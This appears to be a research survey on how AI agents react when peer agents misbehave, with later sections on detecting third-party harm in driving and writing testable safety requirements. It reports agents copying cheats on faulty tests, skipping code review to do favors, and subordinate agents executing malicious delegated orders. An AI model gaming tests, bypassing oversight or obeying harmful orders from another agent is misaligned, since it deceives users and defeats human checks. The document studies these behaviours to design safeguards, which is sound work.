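There is strong evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Agents were much more likely to copy another agent's cheat when the record marked it as accepted than when it was rejected, unlabeled or reversed by an audit. Many also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior. Vaid then examined the internal activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating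 is permitted, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap.

Permission does not fully explain the copying, since many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. Lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases when they saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, compared with 4 of 60 when they did not. Telling them that the snippet came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. The cheaters in that experiment all wrote their own code, so they copied the idea but not the text.

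Agents may also learn from other agents' failures. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, even though they had no cheat to copy. None of the agents with an empty record cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail is evidence that honest work will not pass, which adds pressure to find another way.

The two explanations call for different safeguards. If agents copy the cheating because the system approved it, the system should clearly withdraw its approval and explain why. Vaid found that a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna. If agents copy because the record shows them how to cheat, the system also has to remove the cheating code from the record, which Vaid suggests but has not tested. A designer would be wise to do both and keep a copy of the code where only investigators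 can read it.

### A teammate who cheats, owns up or stays silent

Vaid's agents mostly learned about cheating by reading code. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), some agents were told about it by a teammate. The study put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three, gave each agent an impossible coding task, and added a scripted fourth teammate to each team. In some teams, the scripted teammate posted that it had written the expected answer straight into its code and that "everyone does it". In others, it posted that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

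| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

No model became clearly more honest after hearing a teammate admit to cheating. Kimi's rate of dishonesty fell, but only by 4 agents out of 60. The good example had a larger effect than the bad one, mainly because of DeepSeek.

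The flat rows have different causes. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually cheated before the teammate posted anything, and none of its agents opened the confession. More than 90 percent of the Claude agents read it, but it did not lead them to cheat. Between 87 and 97 percent of Claude agents then told the user about the teammate's cheating in their final report. No other model did so in more than 20 percent of cases. In Vaid's experiments, Claude had reported the test but not the teammate. The difference may be because a plain confession is harder to overlook than a suspicious line of code.

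Some agents copied the teammate's excuse as well as its behavior. Among those that cheated, 14 percent described what they did as normal practice after the teammate confessed, compared with 3 percent when the teammate was silent. They often treated one agent's remark as a group rule. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice", which it had learned about from a single message.

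### When news about a peer makes an agent more careful

The best evidence for caution comes from a simulated office task. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked which supplier to buy printer toner from. The cheapest option cost $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified option cost $5,200. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on such purchases and, in one version, an "unlikely but possible" audit with a $2,400 fine.

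Some requests ended with news that the company's Austin office had bought from an uncertified supplier. In one variant, the office was caught in an audit and paid a fine. In another, there was no audit and the office saved money. The table shows the share of replies that chose a certified supplier when the assistant's instructions mentioned the small fine.

| Model | No news | Austin paid a fine | Austin got away with it |
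|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 38% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84% | 100% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 100% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 92% | 4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 16% | 24% | 4% |

The same misconduct therefore pushed behavior in opposite directions depending on how it ended. The figures for single cells are rough because each is based on at most 25 replies. Qwen's fall from 84 to 52 percent amounts to about eight purchases, and Kimi's ten-point fall could easily be chance. Okamoto and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of the escape story in only two models, Nemotron and Grok. The fine had a larger and more widespread effect.

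It is less clear that the fine made these agents more careful about harm. The message said that Austin's fine was $4,800, twice the amount in the assistant's own instructions, and that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind. An assistant that cared only about money would have had good reason to reconsider. The regulation and the environmental harm from buying uncertified toner had not changed. An agent that becomes careful only when it hears of a punishment would carry on as normal near harm that nobody has punished yet, which is when caution is most useful. The peer was also an office, and the message did not say whether a person or a machine had placed the order.

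This kind of compliance may be fragile too. When the employee wrote that the toner had to arrive quickly, no model chose a certified supplier in more than 9 percent of cases, under the same small fine. Okamoto and colleagues did not combine the deadline with the news of Austin's fine, so nobody knows which would have more effect.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, measured whether an agent hands the problem to a person, which is closer to heightened caution. Three models worked on seven software repairs. Each repair involved a real bug and a test that no correct fix could pass, and the agents were told not to edit the tests. Some agents also read that "Agent-22" had edited the test and finished the task with no penalty. Others read that Agent-22's edit had been blocked and reversed as a violation.

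Zhang used two sets of instructions. The "benchmark" wording told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. The "strict" wording explicitly put the tests out of bounds and warned agents not to treat a peer's behavior as permission. The table shows the number of runs in which agents with the more restrictive of Zhang's two sets of tools escalated to a human.

| Model and wording | No news of a peer | Peer edited the test, no penalty | Peer edited the test, edit reversed |
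|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, benchmark | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, strict | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strict | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, strict | 3 of 6 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

The top row comes closest in this literature to showing an agent become more careful because another agent misbehaved. Claude Fable 5.1 did not edit a test in any condition. When it heard nothing about a peer, it followed the benchmark wording and stopped. When it heard that a peer had misbehaved, it sometimes also told a human, most often when the misconduct had led to a penalty.

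These samples are tiny. If news of an unpunished peer made no difference, both escalations in the first two columns would still fall in the second column 23 percent of the time. The contrast between 0 and 4 is stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce it about 3.5 percent of the time, but it still compares only seven runs with seven. Sol's steady rise disappeared when Zhang gave it a wider set of tools, and neither Sol nor Gemini escalated under the benchmark wording. The difference between the first two rows is more useful to a designer, because changing the instructions moved Fable from never escalating to always escalating, with no misconduct in view.

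Zhang also sent some agents a forged message saying a human had authorized editing the test. Sol had ignored Agent-22's example, but when it had the wider tools and the forged permission, it considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. This fits Vaid's view that apparent approval from an authority matters more than a peer's example.

### Problems that are nobody's job

An agent can refuse to copy misconduct and still do nothing about it. Psychologists call people's tendency to act less when others could act instead *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this tendency in teams of Claude agents that built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep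 the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

A single agent usually leaned toward safety, but a team of eight coders and a manager, all running on the same model, often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

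Srinivasan and colleagues then found that teams were less likely than lone agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents passed the problem to a teammate or explained it away. On average across models, the lone agent scored 24 points better than the team. Accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points. The AI model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's final result, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

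Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and it worked best alongside written safety requirements. This matters because every agent in a team may see a trigger for caution and assume that another will respond. Claude models reliably reported cheating teammates, but they often let patients go untreated when the fault lay outside an agent's assigned part.

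Delegation can weaken caution in a similar way. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six models in pairs, with one agent giving orders to another. In some pairs, up to 65 percent of tool calls were malicious on tasks that the same model mostly refused when a user asked directly. The agent in charge acted as if delegating the work also transferred the blame, and the subordinate obeyed orders it would have rejected on its own. Neither stricter instructions for the subordinate nor reminders to the agent in charge that it remained accountable were enough to solve the problem.

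Apparent agreement among peers can also lead an agent to give up a correct answer. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested models on tracing an identification number through system logs that also contained a decoy. Merely mentioning another agent seldom made a difference, but when the prompt claimed that two agents had agreed on the decoy, GPT-5.4's accuracy in one set of tasks fell from 100 to 23 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. The experiment concerned wrong answers, not misconduct, and the other agents were only described in a line of the prompt. Still, an agent that gives up a correct answer because two others disagree might also drop a correct suspicion that something has gone wrong.

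### Agents that help too readily

Sometimes an agent needs another agent's help to break a rule. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) set up a shared code repository in which each of two agents owned certain files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, who would check that the change harmed nobody. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer went offline. The file's owner could still make the change for the other agent, but only by skipping the review.

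Owners did this at least once in 59 percent of runs on the first benchmark and in 95 percent of runs on a second, built from real software projects. The agents shared no reward and had no instructions to help each other. For about half of the favors on the first benchmark, the owner acted without a direct request, after seeing its colleague's message to the absent reviewer. Owners refused outright in 1.4 percent of tasks.

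In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to a third team that was not there to object. In these tasks, 44 percent of favors did damage, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always found the safe alternative but, like the other models, it skipped the review.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies on one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favors from 86 to 61 percent of tasks, because owners kept volunteering. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended favors. Owners still finished all their own work, but their colleagues could not complete any of the tasks that depended on the missing reviewer. That is a reasonable tradeoff for caution if the reviewer will be back in an hour.

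When agents received automatic feedback on what their earlier changes had broken, including the code responsible, the share of harmful favors on trap tasks fell from 44 to 21 percent. The agents did slightly more favors than before and chose safer ways to do them. They were learning from damage they had caused themselves, and they might learn less from damage caused by others. Still, the result shows that an agent can become more careful without stopping work, provided it learns what went wrong and why.

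### Agents that police one another

Agents occasionally try to enforce the rules themselves. Paglieri and colleagues studied cheating and whistleblowing in large groups of AI research agents in a 2026 case study. According to Zhang, cheating strategies spread through the agents' shared infrastructure while other agents began to report them and enforce norms, without anyone scripting either behavior. Vaid adds that agents who reported a cheat to the group lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. In Vaid's own results, warnings became much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, which suggests another reason the agents failed.

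Zhang saw a milder version in teams of three agents with a shared message board. Claude Fable 5.1 in particular posted reminders about what the team must not do, and escalated. The other agents usually checked a teammate's claim against the code before acting on it. Teams that mixed models from three companies identified the contradictory test in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for all-Sol teams, perhaps because the models tended to do different parts of the job.

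In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied to the cheating teammate and urged it to admit what it had done. The instructions discouraged replying by telling agents not to discuss their tasks. An agent that follows such a rule strictly cannot warn its teammates, so there is good reason to write an exception for safety problems.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

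Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, behave unsafely, and should not go along with a group of agents that is drifting toward something harmful or deceptive. If Claude learns that an AI system has gone rogue, meaning it is acting outside human control, it should report this to its *principals* (the people and companies whose instructions it follows), even if they have not asked. When Claude disagrees with what it is being asked to do, it can raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part.

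The constitution is much more restrictive about reporting to outsiders. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe human misconduct to an outside body could be right in principle, once Claude has exhausted other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to essentially rule out unauthorized whistleblowing, because it thinks Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports from an AI.

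OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, reaches a similar position through different rules. In its 2025 versions, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and it must not take on the job of enforcing laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. Text from tools, files or other agents has no authority by default, so a model should treat a teammate's claim that cheating is fine as information, not permission. An agent should also stay within an agreed scope and limit its side effects.

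Neither document is enough to produce the behavior. Most of the OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, despite explicit instructions not to. Claude's conduct in the cheating experiments matched its constitution well, but the sepsis teams did not show the same care.

### Pausing, telling a principal and contacting outsiders

An agent that sees another agent go wrong can pause its own part of the work, tell a principal, or contact someone outside. These options differ in how much the agent needs to know and how easily anyone can undo a mistake. In the earlier example, one agent has corrupted a customer database and another is about to run the nightly backup, which would overwrite the last good copy.

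The backup agent can pause on fairly weak evidence. If half the customer names have turned into blanks since yesterday, it can pause without knowing who did it or why. Waiting an hour does little harm, and if the blanks turn out to be a planned change, the backup can still run. But a pause is safe only if the agent considers what depends on its work. An agent that stops halfway through moving data between two systems may leave both unusable, so it should first reach a point where the data is complete in at least one place. And a pause that nobody knows about could leave the company without backups for weeks.

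For that reason, the agent should normally tell a principal when it pauses. A useful message would give the facts (which records changed and when), identify what the agent has stopped, and ask for a decision. It should separate what the agent observed from what it suspects, since the other agent may have had permission. A mistaken report takes only a few minutes of a person's time, so the agent can report on evidence well short of proof. In Zhang's experiment, an agent that merely stopped avoided breaking the rule, but only an agent that escalated told a human about the faulty test.

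When an agent reports a violation also matters. The Claude agents in Ozer and colleagues' study mostly named the cheating teammate in their final reports, after the work was over. Reporting then may be soon enough for a faulty test, but it is too late for a database that another agent is still damaging. Vaid's results support warning teammates early too, before anyone approves the bad work.

The message also has to reach a person who can act on it. If the backup agent takes its orders from the agent that corrupted the data, its superior is the agent it needs to report. *Delegated Misalignment* suggests that a subordinate agent may not question its superior's orders. Each agent therefore needs a route to a human that does not pass through another agent. Agents may use such a route if they know about it. When Ozer and colleagues told teams that a human auditor read their chat, the share of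 agents posting there rose from 3 to 6 percent. Most of the posts in the experiment flagged the faulty test, and a dozen addressed the team lead. The posts broke the rule against discussing tasks, but some of those agents may have been looking for someone to report the fault to.

Contacting outsiders, such as the police, a regulator or the affected customers, is much harder to justify. The agent cannot take back an email, and the message may expose private data or accuse an innocent person. An agent that sees only a few files often cannot tell whether a strange instruction is a crime, a test or a misunderstanding, and someone could stage the evidence to provoke a report. One model may also run in thousands of companies at once, so even a low error rate would produce many false accusations.

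The opposing argument is strongest when the principals themselves are doing the harm. If a company's managers order an agent to hide a dangerous defect, telling those managers achieves nothing. The agent can still refuse to take part, but the danger to the public remains. Anthropic accepts this drawback, as it does with its hard constraints.

A company can reduce this drawback by authorizing outside contact in advance. It could let an agent monitoring a chemical plant alert the fire department when two gas sensors pass a set level, or let a purchasing agent report suspected fraud to an independent auditor. The agent then uses a channel its principals have approved and doesn't have to decide for itself when to contact outsiders without their permission.

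## Recognising that someone else is causing harm

Before an agent can slow down, pause or report harm, it has to detect that someone else is causing it. This is harder than detecting an obstacle. To avoid a pedestrian, a car predicts where the pedestrian will go and compares that with its own route, which it already knows. To detect that another car is about to hit the pedestrian, it has to predict the movements of two parties it doesn't control and judge whether their meeting would be harmful, which can be unclear even when the prediction is right, since two people running toward each other may be about to fight or to hug.

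The number of comparisons also grows quickly. With 5 other road users in view, a car has 5 paths to compare with its own, but 10 pairs of paths to compare among the other road users. With 20 in view, there are 190 such pairs.

Developers of collision warnings have been moving away from predicting crashes between other road users. According to *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), early research on dashcam videos tried to predict whether and when a crash would occur, while some recent work covers only threats to the recording car. In *BADAS* (2025), Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues at the dashcam company Nexar blame crashes between other road users for "excessive false alerts". They relabeled standard collections of crash videos to isolate the crashes that involve the recording car. The next version of their model, described in *Beyond the Beep* (2026), still targets only those crashes. That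 makes sense for a device that warns a driver, but a robotaxi that relied on it alone might get no warning when the car beside it was about to hit someone.

### Early and late evidence

Evidence of third-party harm usually gets stronger with time.

| Evidence, from early to late | On the road | Among software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable or rule-breaking behavior | A driver weaves or runs a red light | An agent requests access that its task doesn't need |
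| Converging paths | A car and a pedestrian are heading for the same spot | An agent prepares to delete a table that another agent is using |
| Impact | The car hits the pedestrian | Customer records disappear |
| Aftermath | Someone is lying in the road and traffic has stopped | Other agents report missing data |

Early signs of harm are often not followed by harm, because a weaving driver recovers or a car brakes. An impact is much stronger evidence, but waiting for it delays the response. In the Cruise crash, waiting for the Nissan's impact instead of acting on the converging paths would have added a delay of 1.9 seconds.

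Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, measured the tradeoff between missed crashes and false alarms on videos of crashes that involved the recording car. Their model examines half a second of video and produces 20 scores, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. It raises an alarm if any score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more crashes but causes more false alarms, so the researchers averaged the detection rate over all thresholds that kept false alarms under a cap.

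| Cap on false alarms | Detected at impact | 0.5 s before | 1.0 s before | 1.5 s before | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 84% | 72% | 1.59 s |
| 10% | 84% | 67% | 40% | 21% | 0.86 s |
| 1% | 73% | 34% | 9% | 2% | 0.44 s |

The strictest cap on false alarms eliminates about a quarter of detections at the moment of impact and nearly all detections 1.5 seconds before it. Even the 10 percent cap could allow 12 false early warnings a minute, because the researchers counted false alarms on half-second clips of safe driving, and a minute contains 120 such clips. They consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable.

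General-purpose AI models have the same difficulty. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that led to an accident and 259 that did not, showing them a few seconds at a time. A first warning counted as well timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least a second before the accident. No model gave a well-timed first warning that also named the right danger in more than 20 percent of cases. Models that caught more accidents also raised more false alarms, and they caught more mostly because they gave warnings before any danger was visible.

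Performance varied greatly by setting. In home and surveillance videos, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning was well timed in 56 percent of cases, and it raised false alarms in 23 percent of safe videos. In driving videos, the figures were 6 percent and 82 percent. Zhao, Xie and colleagues suggest that dangers at home, such as open flames, look unusual, whereas the moments before a crash look like ordinary traffic. The tests date from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

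A detector can give a graded risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The model in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) produces a score that rises as abnormal cues build up, which would let a designer attach a small response to a small rise.

### Checking scenes, interactions and behavior separately

One of the few systems with published results for crashes between other road users is Xen, which Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, introduce with the Cruise crash as their motivating example. Xen uses video from one forward-facing camera and runs three checks at once:

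- The scene check predicts the next video frame and compares it with the real one. It also compresses the scene's depth and motion and tries to rebuild them, which works badly for scenes unlike normal driving.
- The interaction check follows pairs of road users. It compresses each pair's recent movements into four numbers and tries to rebuild them. A large error means that the two are moving relative to each other in an unusual way. To limit the work, Xen checks at most 20 pairs, choosing those closest together in the image.
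- The behavior check keeps predicting where each road user will be over the next second. If its predictions for the same moment keep changing, that road user is moving erratically.

Xen converts the results to a common scale based on normal driving. It then smooths them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a value from noisy measurements, and averages them into one score.

The system learns without examples of crashes. Ji and colleagues trained it on the uneventful opening parts of 3,275 dashcam videos and tested it on 1,490 others, each containing a crash or similar event. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random abnormal frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent.

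| Checks in use | AUC, recording car involved | AUC, only others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 76.7% | 64.5% |
| Scene and interaction | 77.4% | 69.1% |
| Scene, interaction and behavior | 77.9% | 71.3% |

The scene check accounts for most of Xen's detection performance when the recording car is involved, because the crash changes the whole image. A crash between two other vehicles may occupy a small part of the image or be partly hidden, so the checks on individual road users improve detection much more. Results also depended on the type of crash. A slightly weaker version of Xen had an AUC of 77 percent when another vehicle hit a pedestrian but only 60 percent when one hit an obstacle, often because the obstacle was out of view.

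The interaction check can also give an earlier warning than the behavior check. Two cars approaching each other at high speed are unusual as a pair before either does anything odd on its own. The behavior check would detect only the sudden stop after they collide.

Xen measures how unusual a scene is, not how harmful it is. An abrupt lane change by the recording car can raise the score as much as a crash does. An AUC of 71 percent is also far too low for a detector that runs all day, as the base-rate calculation below shows.

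Ji and colleagues also tried to use Xen to distinguish crashes involving the recording car from crashes between others. They write that the first kind needs immediate action, while the second "may only need extra attention", which is close to a definition of heightened caution. Xen correctly classified 67 percent of the recording car's own crashes and 58 percent of other people's. A car using this method would therefore mistake about a third of its own crashes for other people's and respond only with extra attention. The method also used each whole video, so a car could not apply it in this form during a crash.

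### Danger in ordinary-looking movement

*SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell apart events that involve similar movement, such as a child running away from a parent and a child running toward one. It introduces a set of 108 video clips, nearly all simulated, covering 15 types of warning sign, including a kidnapping, a bag theft, a police chase, a wobbling cyclist and a vehicle hitting a pedestrian. Some clips have a harmless twin with the same setting, such as a child walking calmly beside the parent. Each type has a severity rating. A high rating calls for slowing or changing course immediately, and a medium one for heightened attention.

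Only some of these, such as a kidnapping, are third-party harm as defined here. An unattended bag is at most contextual risk. But a car near any of them has to interpret what people are doing to one another.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven detectors, and the best had an AUC of 57 percent. Several scored below 50, so they tended to rate the normal footage as stranger than the dangerous footage. According to the researchers, this happens because the detectors look for unusual motion or appearance, and a kidnapper walking at a normal pace shows neither.

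They then asked a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, four questions about still frames from the clips. When asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous or unusual, the model answered yes for all 220 abnormal frames and all 80 normal ones. When asked what the car should do, it raised an alarm on 64 percent of the abnormal frames and 81 percent of the normal ones. Averaged across all four questions, alarms were slightly more common on normal frames (76 percent) than on abnormal ones (68 percent).

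A still frame can't show which way a child is running, and larger models may do better. But Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model, had video in the PaSBench-Video tests and still raised false alarms in most safe driving clips. For now, a designer shouldn't expect a reliable trigger from asking a general model whether a street scene looks dangerous.

### A fast alarm and a slower judge

Many unusual things are harmless, so a detector of unusual scenes needs some way to decide which ones matter. A large language model can often do that, but it may take too long. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, split the job in two in a system called AESOP:

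1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text description. A small language model converts that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. AESOP compares the embedding with stored ones from ordinary operation. If it is less similar to them than about 95 percent of ordinary observations are, AESOP raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model reads the description and decides whether to continue or to use one of several fallback plans, such as landing a drone in a field.
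4. While the larger model works, the robot moves only in ways that keep every fallback plan possible. This usually means slowing down.

In simulated driving scenes, when the object detector made no mistakes, the fast stage flagged 95 percent of abnormal scenes and 5 percent of normal ones. For the slow stage, the researchers gave GPT-4 written descriptions of unusual situations an air taxi might meet. It chose a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous situations and 10 percent of the harmless ones. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the fallback the larger model picked, while a planner that did not allow for the model's response time did so in 23 percent.

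Those flights assumed that the larger model would answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed real queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Neither would have answered within the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts in the Cruise crash, so the benefit would have had to come from slowing down while waiting for an answer.

Speed was still a problem two years later. In the PaSBench-Video tests, a model needed to answer every 0.3 seconds to keep up with the video, and the fastest typically took 3.5 seconds. One solution is to train a smaller model to imitate a large one, as *Beyond the Beep* does so that its collision predictor can run inside the vehicle. Ji and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to Xen as an extra check that updates less often than Xen's other checks. Either approach could work for third-party harm, but the smaller model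 would have to learn from crashes that Nexar's developers chose to leave out.

### Judging another agent's advice

Software agents have to judge what other agents intend. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well they do this when another agent gives them advice. Six models each worked on 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe video game download among malware sites, picking the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or choosing the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and had instructions either to help or to mislead.

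Without advice, each model succeeded about 70 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised the average by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Yet the models could distinguish good advice from bad when asked to rate it. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible step), they rated the malicious adviser's recommendations −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. The models failed mostly because they didn't evaluate the advice before following it.

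These averages do not show how often a model would mistake bad advice for good, which a designer would need to know before using such ratings as a trigger. And because the test involves harm aimed at the agent's own task, it is indirect evidence about whether an agent would notice harm to others.

Robinson and colleagues recovered 18 points of the loss by warning the agent that advice might be manipulative, and 36 points by using a program to decide when to follow the advice. The program asks the model to rate the recommended action without seeing the adviser's argument, and separately asks what it would do with no advice. The program raises or lowers a trust score for the adviser according to the rating, and follows the advice only if the score exceeds the model's usual success rate.

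Both remedies also made agents reject good advice, which lowered success by 16 to 17 points when the adviser was helpful. The program's formula may explain this. Trust starts at 0.5, and a rating of 0.54 raises it only to 0.57, which is below the model's own success rate of about 0.7. On a task with a single decision, the agent therefore ignores advice it has just rated as good.

If the success rate is all that matters, the program is worth using only when at least 32 percent of advisers are malicious, and the warning only when at least 46 percent are. A company might use either one when far fewer advisers are malicious, since installing a virus is worse than missing a bargain. But the figures show how much a safeguard's value depends on how common the harm is.

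### Why most alarms will be wrong

Harm is rare in most places where agents work, and that makes even a good detector wrong most of the time. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of harmful scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless ones, and that harm occurs in 1 scene out of 10,000. In a million scenes:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.
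- The detector is right in 95 of 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent.

Catching more of the harmful scenes would barely help. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal.

| Harmful scenes caught | False alarms in harmless scenes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 49% |

None of the detectors described above comes close to the first row on real traffic.

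An alarm that is right 1 percent of the time is worth acting on, because the chance of harm is 94 times what it was before the alarm. But the agent will respond about 106 times for each harmful scene it catches, so the first response has to cause little delay or risk. A car that eases off the accelerator and loses one second each time will lose less than two minutes per harmful scene caught. Stopping for five minutes each time would add up to almost nine hours, and the car may get hit from behind.

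Stronger evidence can justify a stronger response. A second sign that is as reliable as the first and independent of it raises the chance of harm from about 1 percent to 47 percent. In the Cruise crash, the converging paths were enough reason to stop accelerating, but not clearly enough to brake firmly. Similarly, a software agent could save a copy of a file after one odd request from a teammate, and pause its work once records start to disappear.

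## Writing the requirement

A car that detects a crash in the next lane needs an instruction its software can carry out. "Be more careful" is too vague, because a tester watching a recording could not tell whether the car had complied. A checkable requirement has five parts: a trigger, a response, a time limit, a release condition and exceptions. The table gives a vague and a testable version of each for a car on a city street. The 50-meter figure is invented, and the speed, gap and time limit come from the RSS formula.

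| Part | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dangerous situation nearby | The car detects a collision involving a person within 50 m, with no solid barrier in between |
| Response | Drive carefully | Speed of at most 12 m/s and a gap of at least 27.5 m to the vehicle ahead |
| Time limit | Promptly | Within 2 seconds of detection |
| Release condition | When it is safe | The car has located everyone involved and has passed them all |
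| Exceptions | Unless inappropriate | A police officer directs the car to move, or an ambulance needs the lane |

Without a time limit, the car could slow down after passing the injured person and still comply, and without a release condition, it might keep driving slowly for the rest of the trip.

Exceptions need particular care because a broad one can cancel the rule. Slowing down nearly always delays somebody, so "unless it delays traffic" would excuse almost every failure to slow down. A safer exception changes what the car may do but keeps it in heightened caution. For example, if an ambulance comes up behind, the car may move out of the way at walking pace, but it must still keep clear of anyone on the ground.

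The requirement also needs to define when the time limit starts. If it starts at detection, a car that takes three seconds to detect an impact can meet a two-second limit and still respond five seconds after the impact. In the Cruise crash, the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart. A car that never detects the crash would also comply. The designer therefore needs a separate requirement for the detector, with a time limit that starts at the impact.

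### Normal, heightened, stopped and released

A *state machine* is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Four states are enough for this behavior.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The trigger occurs | Heightened |
| Heightened | The car has no clear way past, may have touched someone, or loses track of a person near its path | Stopped |
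| Heightened | The release condition becomes true | Released |
| Stopped | A person confirms that the space around and under the car is clear | Released |
| Stopped | An officer or remote worker tells the car to make way, after checking that nobody is in its path | Heightened |
| Released | Ten seconds pass without a new trigger | Normal |
| Released | The trigger occurs again | Heightened |

No event takes the car directly from the stopped state to the normal state. Under this design, Cruise's robotaxi could not have started driving to the curb until someone had checked underneath it.

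The released state works like the reset on a factory's emergency stop, which permits a restart without causing one. The car speeds up gently and keeps monitoring the scene. If a detector's score hovers around the alarm threshold, a car with only two states might brake and accelerate repeatedly, making it hard for the drivers behind to predict. The ten-second wait makes this repeated switching less likely.

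The current state also serves as a memory, so the car does not return to normal just because it loses sight of the crash. If it evaluated each camera image separately, it could return to normal as soon as a passing truck blocked its view.

### The driving rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Engineers often use a version called signal temporal logic, in which the basic statements compare a measured quantity, such as speed, with a number. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, defines the main operators of this logic. "*A* until *B*" is true if *B* happens at some point and *A* holds up to then. "Eventually *B*" means *B* happens at some point, and "always *A*" means *A* holds at every point. A designer can attach a time interval to any of these operators.

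With these operators, the driving rule is:

always ( *harm within R* → eventually within *τ* ( ( *speed* ≤ *v* and *gap* ≥ *g* ) until *release* ) )

In words, the requirement is that at every moment of the trip, if the car detects harm within distance *R*, then within *τ* seconds its speed must be at most *v* and its gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least *g*. Both limits must then hold until the release condition is met.

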